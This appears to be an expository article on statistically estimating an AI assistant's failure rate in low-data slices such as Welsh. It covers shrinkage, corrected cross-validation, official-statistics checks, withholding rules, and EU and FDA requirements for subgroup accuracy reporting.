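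*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts language models' accuracy on question-answering datasets from how consistent their answers are. It fits a line to eleven models with known accuracy and uses the line to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. Over 48 predictions, the average error was 3.0 percentage points and the largest was 13.1. For a model with 70% accuracy, a direct estimate would need about 150 labels to match that average error. But the line for each dataset came from other models' graded answers to the same questions, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in a language where nobody has graded any model.

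Agreement between models can be very informative about their accuracy when their mistakes differ. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave four models eye-test charts and compared each model's readings with the majority reading. One model scored 97.2% against the majority and 97.0% against the correct answers, and another scored 44.2% and 43.0%. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because each model's own readings counted toward the majority.

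The method fails when the models share mistakes. If two models are each right 85% of the time and make exactly the same errors, they agree on every answer, just as two perfect models would. No method based only on agreement can detect when a single model is consistently wrong, either. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested two families of advanced language models on financial questions and found cases in which a model gave the same wrong answer to every variation of a question.

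Models trained on the same small collection of Welsh text may well share mistakes in Welsh. If their agreement suddenly falls, the evaluator has a good reason to pay for new labels. Steady agreement is much weaker evidence that the assistant still works, because a mistake that all the models make wouldn't lower it.

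## Whether a borrowed estimate can be checked, and what to report

Borrowing helps most in slices with few labels, where a borrowed estimate is also hardest to check. In the running example, 3 of 20 labeled Welsh conversations were failures, and shrinkage lowered the estimate from 15% to 6.4%. Those 20 labels can't test the new figure fairly, because they helped produce it. They also don't contradict the model, under which 20 labels from a typical language would include three or more failures about 9% of the time.

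New labels make a fairer test, but if the true Welsh rate is 15%, a test on 20 more labels would reject the 6.4% figure only 35% of the time (at the usual 5% significance level). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 75 new labels, which would give a reasonable direct estimate on their own. Evaluators therefore usually check how well the method performs across all slices.

### Why held-out labels overstate the error

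The usual check is cross-validation. The evaluator splits each language's 20 labels into five folds and compares an estimate from 16 labels with the average of the other four.

An average of four held-out labels is a very poor stand-in for the true rate. At a failure rate of 5%, its standard error is 10.9 percentage points. The shrunken estimate is typically off from the true rate by only 1.9 points, but it typically differs from the held-out average by √(1.9² + 10.9²), or about 11 points. Cross-validation would therefore give an error nearly six times the real one. For the direct estimate from 16 labels, it would give 12.2 points instead of 5.4. It would still rank the two estimates correctly, because the same noise inflates both figures, but an evaluator would wrongly conclude that both estimates are useless and that shrinkage hardly matters.

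Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, correct for this noise by subtracting the variance of the held-out averages and adjusting for the fact that all the folds come from one sample. If one fold gets more than its share of the failures, the other folds get fewer, which pushes the two estimates further apart.

The remainder for each slice is roughly the squared distance between the candidate estimate and the direct estimate from all 20 labels, which has its own error. If the 20 Welsh labels happen to include too many failures, so do the folds taken together, and splitting the labels differently won't reveal it. The candidate closest to the direct estimate then gets the best score.

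Dong and Li can't remove this last bias, so they put a limit on it. For two candidates with variances v₁ and v₂, and a direct estimate with variance d, the bias in the difference between their scores is at most about

2 × √(2d(v₁ + v₂))

If the scores differ by less than this limit, the comparison is inconclusive. The limit is large when labels are scarce. For two estimators as precise as the shrunken Welsh one, it is 0.0036. If the better one is typically off by 1.9 points, the other would have to be off by more than 6 points for the comparison to show that it is worse. Adding more languages with 20 labels each doesn't lower the limit.

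The method was tested on 50 simulated surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces, with 1,500 households per province. In all 50, it correctly rejected a model that shrank estimates too much, and it never found a clear winner between two sensible models.

The common alternative of hiding one whole province at a time preferred the bad model in all 50. A model that nearly ignores a province's own data loses little when those data are hidden, but a good model relies on them for its accuracy. Hiding a whole language is therefore a sensible test for languages with no labels, but a misleading way to decide how much to shrink the estimates for languages that have them.

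### Estimating the remaining bias

Kawano and colleagues replace the limit with an estimate of the bias. Leaving out the details of the folds, their score for one slice is approximately

squared error ≈ (candidate − direct)² − d + 2 × Cov(direct, candidate)

Subtracting d removes the direct estimate's noise. The candidate uses the same labels and shares some of that noise, which makes it look closer to the truth than it is, and the covariance term corrects for this. For a Fay–Herriot estimate the covariance is γd, which gives the formula the same form as the Stein estimate of risk that SureMap minimizes.

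They compared four ways of choosing among seven estimators on the PRISM conversations, repeating the test 100 times with a tenth of the ratings each time. Two of the four ways split the labels into one sample for fitting and another for checking.

| Method of checking | True typical error of the chosen estimator (points) | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error as a multiple of true error |
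|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation worked just as well as the corrected version for choosing an estimator. The correction matters for the error the evaluator reports, and so for deciding whether the estimates are good enough to use. Dong and Li's limit did not identify the better estimator in any pair, even with about 108 labels per slice.

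### What an average score can miss

The 1.07 is an average over 100 samples. In the one sample that Kawano and colleagues work through in detail, the method ranked all seven estimators correctly but estimated the best one's error at 1.09 points, when its typical error was 1.53.

With fewer labels, the score would be much noisier. For 50 languages with 20 labels each, the true average squared error of the shrunken estimates is about 3.4 squared percentage points, but the score has a standard error of more than 4, so it could easily come out negative.

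Each score also averages over slices, so a good score doesn't show that the estimate for any single slice is accurate. The formula makes little sense for Welsh alone. After three failures in 20, it estimates that the shrunken estimate is off by about 7.5 points, but after one failure it gives a squared error of −17, which is impossible.

The result also depends on how slices are weighted, and the PRISM test weighted each slice by its share of traffic. If Welsh makes up 0.1% of traffic and its estimate is 8.6 points too low, this adds only 0.07 to the average squared error. If 50 languages were weighted equally, it would add about 1.5. An evaluator concerned about rare languages should average over those languages alone, even though the result will be noisier.

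Large slices sometimes have enough data to compare models within them. In the real Zambian survey, Dong and Li couldn't choose between two sensible models overall, but the model that shrank less was clearly better in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the provinces with the highest literacy. Districts have less data, and the comparison was clear in fewer of them.

### How official statisticians check their estimates

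Luery, in *Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates Program*, notes that US law directs the Department of Education to distribute certain school grants using the latest child poverty estimates, which are borrowed estimates produced by an empirical Bayes method.

The best check is to compare the estimates with a census, which gives the true value for every area. Most of the AI tests described earlier work this way, because the researchers already had every grade. A company could grade all 1,000 Welsh conversations from a single month, then see how closely each method estimates the true failure rate from random samples of 20. This is expensive, and the result may not apply to another rare language.

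An easier check is to compare the estimates with a reliable total. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *SAIPE Methodology*, the Bureau's school district estimates add up to its county estimates, the county estimates to the state estimates, and the state estimates to the national estimate. Suppose an evaluator's estimates for 50 languages, weighted by traffic, give an overall failure rate of 4.5%, while a large random sample gives 5%. The evaluator can multiply every estimate by 5/4.5, which raises the Welsh estimate from 6.4% to 7.1%.

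This corrects an error that all the languages share, but it can't detect one particular to Welsh. If the Welsh estimate is 8.6 points too low, the total changes by less than 0.01 points, and even 5,000 labels measure the total only to within about 0.3 points. Dong and Li warn that estimates can match a total well and still be badly biased for the areas within it, especially when a model shrinks too much.

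Evaluators can also thin a large slice. An evaluator with 2,000 English labels could keep a random 20, estimate the English failure rate as if those were the only English labels, and compare the result with the average of the other 1,980. This tests the method with realistically few labels, but only on common slices. In the earlier example of 40 common languages and ten rare ones, thinning one common language at a time would show typical errors of less than half a point, although the same model was off by about 12 points for the rare languages.

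Outside review is another safeguard. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Small Area Income & Poverty Estimates* page lists three interim reports by a National Academy of Sciences panel on the bureau's child poverty estimates.

### Rules for withholding a figure

Some agencies don't publish figures that are too imprecise. Since 2017, the US National Center for Health Statistics has withheld any percentage that is based on fewer than 30 people or has a 95% interval at least 30 percentage points wide. It also withholds a percentage if the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide and that width is more than 1.3 times the percentage itself.

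Three failures in 20 labels wouldn't pass. Ten failures in 100 would just pass, because the exact interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6% and its width is 127% of the estimate. At an observed rate of 5%, passing takes a little over 200 labels.

An evaluator who adopts such a rule should apply it to the direct estimate. The hierarchical interval for Welsh runs from 2.8% to 10.1%, and its width is only about 113% of the shrunken estimate, so it would pass the rule even though it is narrow mostly because of data from other languages. If a figure is withheld, readers may take the blank cell to mean that nobody found a problem, so it would be better to print the number of labels and the exact bound in its place.

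### What regulators ask for

The EU AI Act's requirement to document accuracy for specific groups applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and it hasn't taken effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on August 2, 2028 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

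The European Union's (2024) annexes also require the technical documentation to cover the accuracy metrics used and any potentially discriminatory impacts, and to include dated and signed test reports. The annex on documentation sets no minimum number of cases per group, and it neither accepts nor rules out model-based estimates. Orrick reports that one of this year's amendments widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make small groups easier to study when evaluators don't know which users belong to them.

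In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers analyze results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other things. If a developer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the study should include enough of those patients to support the claim statistically. Otherwise the developer need only try to include "reasonable numbers of patients for each subgroup".

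The draft gives no figure for either case. As a rough guide, suppose a hospital's risk model fails 3% of the time for Hispanic women over 80. A study would need about 100 of these patients to have an 80% chance of showing, with a two-sided 95% interval, that the failure rate is below 10%. The full diabetes data contain fewer than that.

The draft's advice on validation doesn't discuss estimates borrowed from other subgroups. It says that point estimates without their uncertainty are generally not acceptable for the main analysis, and that developers should set their analysis plan in advance. A developer who wanted to use shrinkage would therefore have a stronger case if they chose the model before seeing the results. Poor results in a subgroup may narrow a device's approved use, and the FDA warns that telling users about a significant risk to a subgroup may not be enough to control it.

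The guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing it is among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after they go on sale.

### Reporting one slice

Suppose the company is deciding whether to let its assistant answer Welsh customers directly. A useful report would give all of these figures together:

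| Figure | Value for Welsh | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 15% (3 failures in 20 labels) | A random sample of Welsh conversations |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 34.4% | The same |
| Borrowed estimate | 6.4% (interval 2.8% to 10.1%) | Welsh being like the other languages |
| Shrinkage weight | 0.14 | The estimated spread between languages |
| Borrowed estimate, adjusted for training text | 12.1% | The trend between training text and failure rate |
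| Assumed shift | At most 5 points | A judgment about how use will change |
| Exact bound plus shift | 39.4% | The random sample and that judgment |

What the company should do depends on the highest failure rate it can accept for the task:

| Task in Welsh | Highest acceptable failure rate | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that staff will rewrite | 50% | Release, since even the bound plus the shift is lower |
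| Answers sent straight to customers | 10% | Collect more labels, with staff checking answers meanwhile |
| Changes to customers' payments | 1% | Don't release, since the exact interval starts at 3.2% |

The choice of figure matters most for the second task. The company would probably release the assistant if the report gave only the borrowed estimate of 6.4%, but not if it gave only the direct estimate or the bound. The shrinkage weight shows that 86% of the borrowed estimate comes from the prediction based on other languages. Adding training text to the model, which is also reasonable, puts the estimate above the limit, and a shift of 5 points would too.

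More labels could bring the exact bound below 10% if the company ignores the possible shift. If the true Welsh rate is 3%, 100 new labels have about an 80% chance of doing so. If the rate is 6.4%, the same chance requires nearly 400. But if the company keeps its 5-point allowance for shift, the bound from the test has to be below 5%, and no number of labels can be expected to achieve that at a true rate of 6.4%.

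Restricted use can then be more informative than a longer test. If staff check every Welsh answer before it goes out, they protect customers from the failures they catch, and each check can provide a labelled example from actual use. After a month or two, the company would have a direct estimate that needs a much smaller allowance for shift, provided customers keep using the assistant the same way once the checks end.
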